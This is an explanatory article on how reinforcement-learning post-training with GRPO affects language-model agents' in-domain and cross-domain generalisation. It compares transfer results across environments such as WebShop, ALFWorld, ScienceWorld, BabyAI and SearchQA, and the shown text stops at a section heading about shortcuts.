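# In-domain and cross-domain generalisation in reinforcement-learning post-training of language-model agents

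## How agents are trained by reinforcement learning, and two kinds of held-out test

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task over many turns. It writes an action, such as a search query or a command, reads the text that comes back, and writes the next action. Developers turn a general-purpose model into a capable agent by post-training, the stage after the model's initial learning from a large body of text. Reinforcement learning has become one of the main post-training methods. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the behaviour that scored well more likely.

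Such training usually raises the score on new tasks of the kind the agent practised, but a separate test is needed to show whether it helps with anything else. If an agent has practised buying clothes in a simulated shop, success on new shopping requests is in-domain generalisation, while success in a household simulator or on maths problems is cross-domain generalisation. Papers call both "generalisation", and Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that much of the evidence reported for reinforcement learning concerns the in-domain kind.

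### Agent, environment, rollout and reward

The environment is the program that the agent acts in. It keeps a state, accepts some actions and rejects others, changes the state when the agent acts, and computes a reward, the number that training tries to increase. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a typical one: a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products scraped from amazon.com and 12,087 shopping requests written by crowd workers. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, with soft soles, for under 90 dollars. The agent starts on a search page, types a query, opens a product from the results, picks a colour and size, and clicks the button to buy. That click ends the attempt, and the program compares the purchase with the request:

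$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + 1[\text{price within limit}]}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the reward when the agent buys the wrong type of product. The sneaker request contains two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. An agent that buys waterproof, soft-soled sneakers within the budget but in plain white earns (2 + 0 + 1)/(2 + 1 + 1), or 0.75.

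Many training set-ups use a cruder reward. In WebShop as in their other environments, Liu and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for complete success and 0 for anything less, so a near miss received the same reward as a hopeless attempt. They also deducted 0.1 for actions that the environment could not accept.

A rollout (or trajectory) $\tau$ is one complete attempt at a task, from instruction to final reward. The agent receives a task $x$, and at each turn $t$ it reads a state description $s_t$ and produces an action $a_t$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, x)$. The action is everything the model writes in that turn, including any reasoning before the command. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with parameters $\theta$. Training looks for parameters that maximise the expected value of $R(\tau)$, the sum of the rewards along the rollout.

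The state description is usually partial. An agent in a simulated kitchen cannot see what a closed drawer contains until it opens the drawer. What the model reads also depends on the harness, the software between the model and the environment. The harness writes the prompt, sets how much history to include and extracts the command from the model's output. In Liu and colleagues' sample WebShop prompt, the agent has taken 14 steps but sees only the latest two observations, along with a list of available clicks.

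### One GRPO update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and used it to train a model on maths problems. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as the most commonly used reinforcement-learning algorithm for language-model agents. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how much reward the model will receive. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward from several attempts at the same task.

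Each update begins by sampling several rollouts of each task. Liu and colleagues drew 8 rollouts for each of 16 tasks at every training step, 128 in all. *Agent World Model* (2026), a project that trains agents in machine-written environments, used 16 rollouts for each of 64 tasks and therefore ran 1,024 copies of its environments at once. Rollouts of the same task share an instruction but diverge because the model samples its words at random, so one attempt may open the right drawer early and another may never find it.

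Once each rollout has a reward, GRPO computes its advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}$$

If two of eight rollouts succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2 \times 6}/8 \approx 0.433$. Each successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failed one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Rewards of 10 and 0 would give the same advantages, because the mean and standard deviation would also be ten times larger.

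The algorithm then assigns each rollout's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in it. Tokens in the two successful attempts become more probable in the contexts where they occurred, and tokens in the six failures become less probable. Because the advantage doesn't depend on whether an individual action helped, a pointless trip to the fridge in a successful rollout gets +1.73, and an excellent search query at the start of a failed one gets −0.58. The algorithm can distinguish useful actions from incidental ones only over many rollouts, and only if the two do not always occur together.

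Two devices limit how far the model moves. For each token the algorithm compares the new probability with the probability at sampling time. Write $\rho$ for the ratio of new to old. The quantity that training maximises is, for each token,

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

so that once a rewarded token's probability has risen by the fraction $\epsilon$, pushing it higher brings no further gain. The same holds in reverse for penalised tokens. The other device is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has drifted from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues weighted this penalty at 0.01 and *DeepSeekMath* at 0.04. It is the only term in the objective that ties the model to its earlier behaviour. The rest compares attempts at training tasks with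 one another, and no term measures performance anywhere else.

When all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves a more general result for rewards of 0 and 1. If $k$ of $N$ rollouts succeed, the update points from the average failed rollout towards the average successful one, and it scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sqrt{k(N-k)}/N$. For groups of eight, that factor is 0.5 when four succeed, 0.433 when two do, 0.331 when one does, and zero when none or all do.

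Such silent groups are common. On a collection of about 215,000 maths problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% for groups of eight. If the model solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ rollouts in a group succeed or all fail is $p^N + (1-p)^N$. For eight rollouts, this is about 10% at a success rate of 25% and about 78% at a success rate of 3%. An agent that almost never succeeds therefore learns almost nothing from its reward. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, its success rate started near zero and stayed there despite extensive reinforcement learning. To get a usable initial policy (the model from which reinforcement learning starts), they first had to use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given outputs, in this case expert demonstrations.

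Dividing by the standard deviation favours questions on which the answers vary little in correctness, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. A lone success among eight answers gets an advantage of +2.65, while each success in an evenly split group gets only +1. The division can also give the deduction for invalid actions more influence than its size suggests. If the deduction is applied before normalisation and only one of eight failed rollouts contains a malformed command, the eight rewards no longer tie. That rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, the same size as a lone success's but negative, and the model learns to write valid commands from a group in which it never solved the task.

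### The environments

Seven environments recur in the experiments on generalisation, and all present the world as text. WebShop is the simulated shop. ALFWorld is a simulated household in which the agent moves between furniture and appliances with commands such as "open fridge" and "take apple". *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) defines six types of task, including heating an object and putting it somewhere, cleaning an object, and examining an object under a lamp.

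ScienceWorld, which Liu and colleagues abbreviate to SciWorld, is set in a laboratory. *ScienceWorld* (2022) describes 30 tasks from 10 topics in the elementary-school science curriculum. The tasks are built on simulations of heat, electrical circuits, chemical reactions and living things. In one task, the agent must find out whether an unknown substance conducts electricity, then put it in a blue box if it does or an orange box if it does not.

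Sokoban is a puzzle on a small grid in which the player pushes a box onto a target square. The player cannot pull the box back, so a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. BabyAI is also a grid world, with rooms that contain balls, boxes, keys and locked doors. *BabyAI* (2018) introduced it with instructions in a simplified artificial language, and *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) added a version that describes the agent's surroundings in words.

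Xi and colleagues use the remaining two environments, TextCraft and SearchQA. In TextCraft, the agent crafts Minecraft items using three commands: get an ingredient, craft an item, and check the inventory. In SearchQA, it answers factual questions using a search engine, and its only actions are to search and to answer.

### Two definitions and the gap between them

Liu and colleagues define the two kinds of generalisation in both words and symbols. An in-domain test uses held-out cases from a task space similar but not identical to the one used in training. Their example is shopping on Amazon versus eBay. A cross-domain test uses tasks with "substantially different tools, states, or goals", as when an agent moves from shopping to solving mathematical problems.

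The formal version starts from a collection of environments $e_i$, each with a set of tasks $\mathcal{T}_i$. For in-domain testing, one splits the tasks inside every environment into two sets that share no member:

$$\mathcal{T}_i = \mathcal{T}_i^{\text{train}} \cup \mathcal{T}_i^{\text{val}}, \qquad \mathcal{T}_i^{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{T}_i^{\text{val}} = \emptyset$$

The agent trains on the first set and faces the second. For cross-domain testing, one splits the environments themselves. If $\mathcal{I}^{\text{train}}$ lists the environments used for training and $\mathcal{I}^{\text{eval}}$ those used for testing, then

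$$\mathcal{I}^{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{I}^{\text{eval}} = \emptyset$$

Liu and colleagues trained agents on one of four environments at a time and tested them on the other three. Whether a test is in-domain or cross-domain depends on the training set. ALFWorld is a cross-domain test for an agent trained only on Sokoban. If the training set also included some ALFWorld tasks, the remaining ones would be an in-domain test.

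The formal definition of the split requires only that the environments be different, while the verbal definition requires that they differ substantially. The formal definition also doesn't specify what counts as one environment. For example, Amazon and eBay are two websites with separate catalogues and search engines. If they count as two environments, moving from one to the other is cross-domain under the formal definition. If they count as one shopping environment, the move is in-domain, which is how Liu and colleagues class it.

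Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, give a sharper criterion for when two environments differ. They treat an environment as an executable set of rules covering its states, the actions it accepts, how actions change the state, what the agent observes, and the signals it returns. A task is a goal, constraints, starting conditions and a check for success within those rules. Changing the available actions or their effects therefore creates a new environment, but changing only the goal does not. They define the distance between two environments using a set of probing policies that act in both. Each policy produces a distribution of what comes back from each environment, and the distance is the largest difference between the two distributions across all the policies. If the distance is zero, the agent cannot tell the environments apart, and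 they count as the same even if their hidden code differs.

This settles when two environments are the same, but it helps less with how different they are, so whether they differ "substantially" remains a judgement. Two shops with different catalogues could be told apart from the first results page, and many common measures of divergence would then put them as far apart as a shop and a chess program.

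### A ladder of shifts

It is more useful to ask how much a test differs from training, and in what way. The table lists the common cases, roughly in order of how much they differ.

| Shift | What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New task instances | The particular request or layout | WebShop's 500 test requests, from the same pool as its 10,587 training requests |
| Harder tasks | How often the starting model succeeds | Training on easy tasks and testing on hard ones, as Xi and colleagues did |
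| New task families | The type of goal, under the same rules | Training on ALFWorld's heating tasks and testing on its cooling tasks |
| New harness | The prompt, the tool format or the presentation of observations | Sokoban as a list of coordinates instead of a matrix |
| New environment | Objects, actions and their effects | ALFWorld to ScienceWorld |
| New kind of work | The purpose of the activity and the knowledge it requires | Shopping to mathematics |

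The order is only approximate. Difficulty has no fixed place in it, since Xi and colleagues sorted tasks into easy and hard by the success rate of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, over eight attempts, and using another model might have produced a different split. ALFWorld's test sets fall between its levels. One contains familiar tasks in familiar rooms with the objects moved, and the other puts the agent in rooms it has never seen, with new layouts. Shridhar and colleagues call the new rooms a test of out-of-distribution generalisation. Liu and colleagues used what they call the out-of-domain split of ALFWorld to measure in-domain performance, which is consistent with their definition because the commands and types of goal are the same as in training.

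The meaning of "out-of-domain" also varies in single-turn work. *DeepSeekMath* trained on questions related to two maths benchmarks and counted every other benchmark as out-of-domain, including a Chinese maths test and the same two benchmarks with a programming tool allowed. These tests are close to the training tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether maths training helps an agent with shopping tasks.

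A new harness is a difficult rung to classify. The underlying task stays the same, but what the model reads or has to write changes, and by the criterion of Zhang and colleagues a changed action interface makes a new environment. Such changes occur between published studies, often without being pointed out. The ALFWorld prompts of Liu and colleagues list every permitted command at each turn, whereas Xi and colleagues record ALFWorld as an environment that supplies no such list. An agent from one study would meet an unfamiliar interface in the other, under the same benchmark name. These details can also affect learning. Liu and colleagues switched Sokoban from a matrix to coordinates because their 8-billion-parameter model made no meaningful progress on the matrix. A sensible convention is to count the first three rungs as in-domain and the last two as cross-domain, and to report changes of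 harness separately.

### Hard cases

Yao and colleagues tested the move from Amazon to eBay in 2022. They gave agents trained in WebShop 100 requests on each live site, with no further training. The agent trained on human demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning succeeded on 28.7% of test requests in WebShop, 25% on Amazon and 21% on eBay. With 100 requests per site, the four-point gap between Amazon and eBay could easily be due to chance. People's success rate also fell, from 65% on Amazon to 40% on eBay, so some of the requests were probably harder to satisfy there.

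Liu and colleagues' label fits this result, partly because of the harness. Yao and colleagues wrote a translator that converted the live pages into WebShop's plain format, so the agent met the same few page types and the same two kinds of action, searching and choosing, with a different catalogue and search engine. Had the agent faced eBay's raw pages, the same move would have been a much larger change. The agents were also small by current standards. One model wrote queries and another chose what to click, and reinforcement learning adjusted only the second. Their success is therefore little evidence of how a modern agent, which writes every token itself, would handle the same change of site.

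Liu and colleagues count the move from ALFWorld to ScienceWorld as cross-domain, although they describe ScienceWorld as offering similar manipulation tasks in a laboratory. In both, the agent walks between rooms, opens containers and moves objects by typed command. But differences in the prompts and goals support their classification. Their ALFWorld prompt lists complete commands for the agent to choose from, while their ScienceWorld prompt lists templates such as "connect OBJ to OBJ", along with dozens of objects to fill them in, down to the separate terminals of a wire. ScienceWorld's goals require an experiment and a conclusion, whereas ALFWorld's mostly require fetching, heating and placing objects. Xi and colleagues similarly treat WebShop and SearchQA as separate environments, while remarking that both revolve around search. If training on one improves performance on the other, the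 gain is cross-domain by the formal definition, but it may come from something as specific as writing better queries.

An environment can also be unseen in one stage of training but not in another. The demonstrations used to train Liu and colleagues' initial policy came mostly from ScienceWorld, with smaller shares from ALFWorld and WebShop. When that model is later trained by reinforcement learning on Sokoban and tested on ScienceWorld, the environment is new to that stage, but the model has already seen it in the demonstrations. Transfer, the change in score on a domain absent from training, therefore has to be measured against the initial policy and for a named stage of training.

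The hardest cases to classify involve tool servers. Many recent agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which a server publishes a list of functions and a model calls them. *Agent-World* (2026) builds its training environments from the metadata of real MCP servers, adding matching databases and working tools. *Agent World Model* tests its agents on three benchmarks it describes as out-of-distribution. One of them, MCP-Universe, uses real servers for tasks such as navigation, financial analysis and web search. *Agent World Model* adapts the benchmarks so that the agent reaches every tool through the same two calls, one that lists the tools and one that uses them.

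Training and test can therefore share the outer interface alone or the servers behind it as well. If training also used those two calls, the interface is familiar but the tools behind it may still be new, much as the translator made eBay look like WebShop. If the tools are new, the environment changes while the harness stays the same. If training and test use the same servers, the agent has already seen the function names, the required arguments and the form of the results, and only the requests are new. By the criterion of Zhang and colleagues, those requests are new tasks under old rules, even if the benchmark has a different name. An average over a benchmark that shares some of its servers with training mixes in-domain tasks on the familiar servers with cross-domain tasks on the rest.

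## What training in one environment does to scores in others

The simplest measurements of transfer use single-turn problems, in which the model reads a question and writes one answer. The agent experiments use multi-turn tasks, and scores outside the training environment rose in one of the two main experiments and fell in the other.

### Maths, code and other questions

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) first examined 18 open-weight models that other developers had trained on publicly disclosed data. It compared each with its starting model on 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and what the paper calls knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medical, legal and financial questions. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

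Results vary widely between models. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in-domain and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points on both. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in-domain. The medians, +1.7 in-domain and −2.5 elsewhere, are a little closer to zero than the averages. Some of the largest gains probably have little to do with reasoning. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter coding model solved 0.5% of the basic programming problems in the MBPP benchmark, and afterwards it solved 76.8%. A model built for coding should solve more than 0.5%, so much of that gain may come from learning to answer in a form that the scoring program accepts.

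These 18 models also differ in data, algorithm and settings, so Hu and colleagues used GRPO to train three copies of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with identical settings. They trained each copy on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The maths copy gained 3.13 points on maths and lost 1.81 points on everything else, and both changes were statistically significant. None of the copies improved significantly on the two domains it was not trained on, taken together.

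Maths training had different effects on the unfamiliar domains. Code accuracy rose from 17.5% to 20.3% on LiveCodeBench and from 65.2% to 68.9% on HumanEval. Of the five knowledge benchmarks, the financial one fell from 52.0% to 44.7%, one medical benchmark fell by 2.8 points, and the other three changed by two points or less. The copy of the model trained on knowledge questions improved significantly on maths but got significantly worse on the knowledge benchmarks, even though its reward had risen by 71% during training. Its training and test questions were all classed as knowledge questions, but questions from different fields, such as finance and medicine, may have little else in common.

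Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the reasoning is across domains. They had one language model solve sample problems from each benchmark and another label each step of the solutions as planning, setting up, executing, checking and so on. They then measured how much the mix of steps differed between domains. The divergence was 0.18 between maths and code, 0.29 between maths and knowledge questions, and 0.69 between code and knowledge questions. The low divergence between maths and code fits the gains on code after maths training. But the measure cannot explain why knowledge training helped maths while maths training hurt the knowledge benchmarks, because it is the same in both directions.

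Hu and colleagues also repeated the maths training on another starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained 6.47 points in-domain and 1.41 points elsewhere. The 5.06-point gap is almost the same as the 4.94 points for the Qwen-based model, and they take this as evidence that the gap comes from the training itself. But maths training slightly lowered the Qwen-based model's scores elsewhere, rather than raising them.

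### From easy tasks to hard ones in the same environment

Xi and colleagues ran both an in-domain and a cross-domain version of this experiment on agents. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and scored each agent by its average over eight attempts at each test task. In the in-domain version, they trained an agent on only the easy tasks of one environment and then tested it on the hard ones.

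In WebShop, training on easy shopping requests raised the 7B model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on the hard requests themselves raised it to 81.4, only about four points higher. The table gives the 7B model's scores on hard tasks in all five environments.

| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
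| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

In WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, training on easy tasks alone produced more than 90% of the gain from training on hard tasks, compared with 76% in TextCraft and 64% in SearchQA. The shares are probably high because easy and hard tasks have the same commands, kinds of feedback and ways of going wrong, so an agent that has mastered these on easy tasks needs little more for the hard ones. SearchQA has only two commands to master, and its hard questions presumably depend on finding the right facts, which practice on easy questions may not teach.

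The trained agents also made fewer unnecessary moves. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B model needed 4.2 turns per task on average instead of 10.8, and wrote 161 tokens instead of 625.

Xi and colleagues report that training on easy tasks first and hard tasks afterwards gives the best results in most cases. By their overall scores, that order came first in five of ten comparisons (two models in five environments). In the other five, the best score came from training on a random mixture of all the tasks, the hard tasks alone or the easy tasks alone. The order seems to matter much less than whether the model trains in the environment at all.

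### Five environments, trained one at a time

In the cross-domain version, each agent trained in one environment and then took the tests of all five. Write $b_j$ for a model's score in environment $j$ before training, and $s_{ij}$ for its score in environment $j$ after training in environment $i$. The two averages of interest are

$$\text{in-domain} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i}(s_{ii}-b_i), \qquad \text{cross-domain} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i \neq j}(s_{ij}-b_j)$$

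The next table gives the starting scores and, below them, the change after training. In-domain changes are in bold.

| Model and training environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Mean of the four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7B, starting score** | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.91 |
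| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** | −3.23 |
| **3B, starting score** | 15.3 | 23.7 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 61.8 | |
| WebShop | **+72.6** | +2.2 | +4.0 | +9.9 | +9.1 | +6.29 |
| SearchQA | +7.7 | **+18.1** | +8.3 | −1.1 | +3.9 | +4.69 |
| TextCraft | −0.8 | −1.5 | **+59.4** | −2.2 | +1.9 | −0.66 |
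| ALFWorld | +6.6 | −0.2 | +10.4 | **+78.6** | +2.9 | +4.91 |
| BabyAI | +13.1 | −1.0 | +2.3 | −8.7 | **+24.7** | +1.40 |

For the 7B model the five in-domain gains add up to 207.3 points, an average of 41.5. The twenty cross-domain changes average +3.44. For the 3B model the corresponding figures are 50.7 and +3.32. An agent therefore gained between 12 and 15 times as much in the environment where it practised as in an environment where it did not. (The original table also has a column for the average over all five environments, and its entry for the 3B model trained on SearchQA, +4.56, is a slip: the scores in that row give +7.37.)

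The cross-domain changes are positive in 15 of 20 cases for the 7B model and 13 of 20 for the 3B model. A small change is weak evidence on its own. Averaging over eight attempts reduces the role of luck in testing, but a second training run could still produce a somewhat different agent, and Xi and colleagues give one score per pairing with no spread across training runs. The test sets are also small, with 90 tasks in BabyAI and 100 in TextCraft.

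The average cross-domain gain depends heavily on which environments are used for testing. After training in the other four environments, the 7B model gained an average of 10.6 points in BabyAI and 4.2 in TextCraft, but its score barely changed in SearchQA (−0.1) and fell by 1.4 in ALFWorld. The 3B model similarly gained 4.4 points in BabyAI and 6.2 in TextCraft, with small losses in SearchQA and ALFWorld. If BabyAI were dropped from the tests, the 7B model's cross-domain average would fall from 3.44 to about 1.7.

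Xi and colleagues suggest that training in other environments transfers easily to BabyAI and TextCraft because these two require little background knowledge. They attribute the difficulty of ALFWorld and SearchQA to strict checking of commands and sparse feedback. ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which gives the agent no hint about what to fix.

The paper's own list of environment traits doesn't fit this account well. The five traits are whether rewards are graded, whether command checking is strict, whether the environment lists valid actions, whether tasks need world knowledge, and whether observations have a fixed structure. TextCraft and ALFWorld match on all five, yet TextCraft is easy to reach and ALFWorld is hard, so the difference must come from something not on the list. One candidate is the number of commands, three in TextCraft and thirteen in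 ALFWorld.

The clearest case of useful transfer is from SearchQA to WebShop. Training on SearchQA raised the 3B model's WebShop score by 7.7 points and the 7B model's by 18.5. In one example that Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got a page of irrelevant products, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right item. Training on WebShop raised SearchQA scores by only about two points. SearchQA scores are hard to raise even by training on SearchQA itself, which added just 14.9 points for the 7B model.

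In two other experiments, transfer also depended on the pair of environments. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six social tasks, one at a time. The two largest cross-domain gains were between its two price-negotiation environments, Craigslist and Marketplace. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. The Marketplace-trained agent scored 0.838 on its own task, but the average change across the other five environments was close to zero. Craigslist was one of those five and gained 0.184, so scores in the remaining four must have fallen slightly on average. *Gym-V* (2026) trained agents that take images as input on four multi-turn games and found limited gains across games, except that FrozenLake scores improved substantially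 after training on several of the others. Training on FrozenLake lowered the score in 2048, a number puzzle, by 2.7.

The largest drop in Xi and colleagues' table is in the 7B model's WebShop score, which fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training on BabyAI. They think the agent came to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides. The same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. In six of the twenty pairs of training and test environments, training raised the score of one model and lowered that of the other. On average, training on TextCraft slightly lowered the 3B model's scores in the other environments, but it helped the 7B model more than training on any other environment did.

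The agents also failed in different ways outside the environment they were trained in. Xi and colleagues had a language model sort failed attempts into eight types. In WebShop, the agent contradicted itself or forgot what it had already done in 4.3% of failures by agents trained there and 21.9% of failures by agents trained elsewhere. In SearchQA, the share of failures with guessed or invented answers was similar for agents trained there (23.8%) and elsewhere (21.2%), so training on search questions did not stop the agents from guessing. These are shares of failures rather than of all attempts, and agents trained in WebShop failed far less often there.

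The first version of *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* described transfer to unseen environments as "weaker" than generalisation across difficulty, while the ICML 2026 version describes it as "unstable". The new word fits the results table, where the same training can raise one model's score by 13 points and lower another's by 18.

### Four environments, and mostly losses

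Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and ScienceWorld, and most cross-domain scores fell. The model's initial success rates in WebShop and ScienceWorld were too close to zero for a test to show a loss (a floor effect), so the researchers prepared two initial policies. They made the first, V1, with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which raised the success rate there to 34.4%. V1 still scored only 3.1% in ScienceWorld, so they left that environment out of its runs. They made the second, V2, with the supervised fine-tuning that ScienceWorld required.

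Each run trained an initial policy for 150 steps in one environment. Every run was repeated with three random seeds, and scores were averaged over the last four saved versions of the agent, from step 105 to step 150. This makes each score steadier than one from a single final model. In the table, the starting rows give success rates in per cent and the other rows give changes in percentage points.

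| Initial policy and training environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **V1, starting score** | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| ALFWorld | **+47.2** | −19.2 | +1.5 | not tested |
| WebShop | −15.0 | **+23.6** | +0.3 | not tested |
| Sokoban | −5.3 | −19.4 | **+36.0** | not tested |
| **V2, starting score** | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **+60.6** | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 |
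| WebShop | −4.9 | **+28.7** | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| Sokoban | −1.9 | −4.3 | **+35.7** | −5.0 |
| ScienceWorld | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | **+20.2** |

When training started from the V1 policy, four of the six cross-domain scores fell and two, both in Sokoban, rose very slightly. The average change across all six was −9.5 points. When it started from V2, all twelve cross-domain scores fell, by an average of 4.4 points, which is nearly a fifth of the average starting score of 23.1%. In-domain scores rose by about 36 points on average from either policy.

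All twelve scores fell, which would be very unlikely if each change were an independent coin toss. The changes are not quite independent, though, because the three in each column share one starting score. If V2 happened to do unusually well when first tested in Sokoban, all three Sokoban changes would look worse than they should. Liu and colleagues also chose how long to fine-tune V2 to get the best balance across the four environments, which could make its starting scores slightly too high. Such effects could account for drops of about two points, but the fall from 18.0% to 10.0% in ScienceWorld is harder to explain this way.

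The paper reports two different pairs of success rates for WebShop after ALFWorld training. The main table gives 15.2% from V1 and 30.5% from V2, but a later table comparing the two initial policies gives 10.8% and 17.8% for what should be the same runs. The table above uses the higher figures because they are more likely to be right. Two other tables repeat them, and the paper's ranking of environments treats the V1 agents trained on ALFWorld and Sokoban as tied in WebShop. The Sokoban agent scored 15.0%, so a tie fits 15.2% but not 10.8%. With the lower figures, the average loss would be 10.3 points from V1 and 5.4 from V2, and none of the changes in score would switch sign. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version mentions no correction.

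### Why one study finds small gains and the other losses

Both studies found in-domain gains of tens of points and much smaller changes elsewhere. Scores in other environments rose by about 3 points in Xi and colleagues' study and fell by 4 to 10 points in Liu and colleagues' study. Larger in-domain gains do not seem to cause the losses, since Xi and colleagues' agents improved more in their own environments than Liu and colleagues' agents did.

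The choice of environments explains only some of the difference. WebShop and ALFWorld appear in both studies, so two of the pairings can be compared directly.

| Initial policy | Trained on ALFWorld, tested on WebShop | Trained on WebShop, tested on ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | +6.6 | +9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +5.7 | −2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, V1 | −19.2 | −15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, V2 | −7.8 | −4.9 |

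After ALFWorld training, both Qwen models improved in WebShop and both versions of Llama got worse. After WebShop training, only the smallest model improved in ALFWorld.

The two studies measured slightly different things. Liu and colleagues counted only complete successes. Xi and colleagues class WebShop and BabyAI as environments with graded rewards, and their scores there seem to include partial credit. Several of their WebShop averages are values that a pure success rate over 200 tasks with eight attempts each could not produce. With partial credit, a modest improvement in general competence would show up sooner. In the three environments where Xi and colleagues score only success or failure, the cross-domain average is still positive but much closer to zero, at +0.9 points for the 7B model and +1.9 for the 3B model.

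The two studies also used different harnesses. Xi and colleagues' agents could read the whole history of an attempt, while the WebShop agents in Liu and colleagues' example saw only the last two observations. An ALFWorld attempt could run for up to 50 turns in Liu and colleagues' set-up and up to 20 in Xi and colleagues' tests. Neither study varied these settings, so their effect on transfer is unknown.

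The model family could matter more. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the scores of Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models trained on identical maths data moved in opposite directions on many other kinds of task. Qwen models do not always transfer better than Llama models, however. In Hu and colleagues' single-turn results, the Llama model improved on other domains after maths training, while the Qwen-based model got worse. The effect of a model family seems to depend on the particular model and on what it has already learned.

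The two agent studies differ most in what their models had already learned. Xi and colleagues started from models as released by their developer, whereas V1 had scored near zero in WebShop until 20 steps of reinforcement learning just beforehand. V1's two largest losses, of 19.2 and 19.4 points, were both in WebShop, and excluding WebShop scores reduces its average loss from 9.5 points to 4.6. A skill learned so recently may be easy to overwrite, but recency cannot explain all the losses, because V1 also lost 15 points in ALFWorld, where it had received no prior reinforcement learning.

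Whether these scores show a loss or a gain depends on the baseline. After ALFWorld training, V1 succeeded on 15.2% of WebShop tasks. This is far below V1's score before that training, but about 15 points above the score of the original Llama, which completed almost no WebShop tasks. The gain over Llama came from the 20 steps of training in WebShop, not from the ALFWorld training.

A released chat model may also lack some general skills, such as writing one valid command at a time and stopping when the task is done. Training in almost any environment could teach these skills, and they would help in almost any other. V1 and V2 had already had some training as agents, so they would have less to gain in this way.

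Xi and colleagues' data allow a rough check, because they also took each trained 7B agent and trained it again in a second environment. The second round raised scores in the three environments the agent had still not trained in by an average of only 0.3 points over 60 comparisons, against 3.4 for the first round. We would expect this if the agents had already learned most of the general lessons in the first round. But individual changes ranged from −23 to +23 points, and 38 of the 60 were still positive. Starting from an already trained agent could explain why the small gains disappear, but not why all twelve of V2's scores fell.

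## Why reward in one environment favours shortcuts

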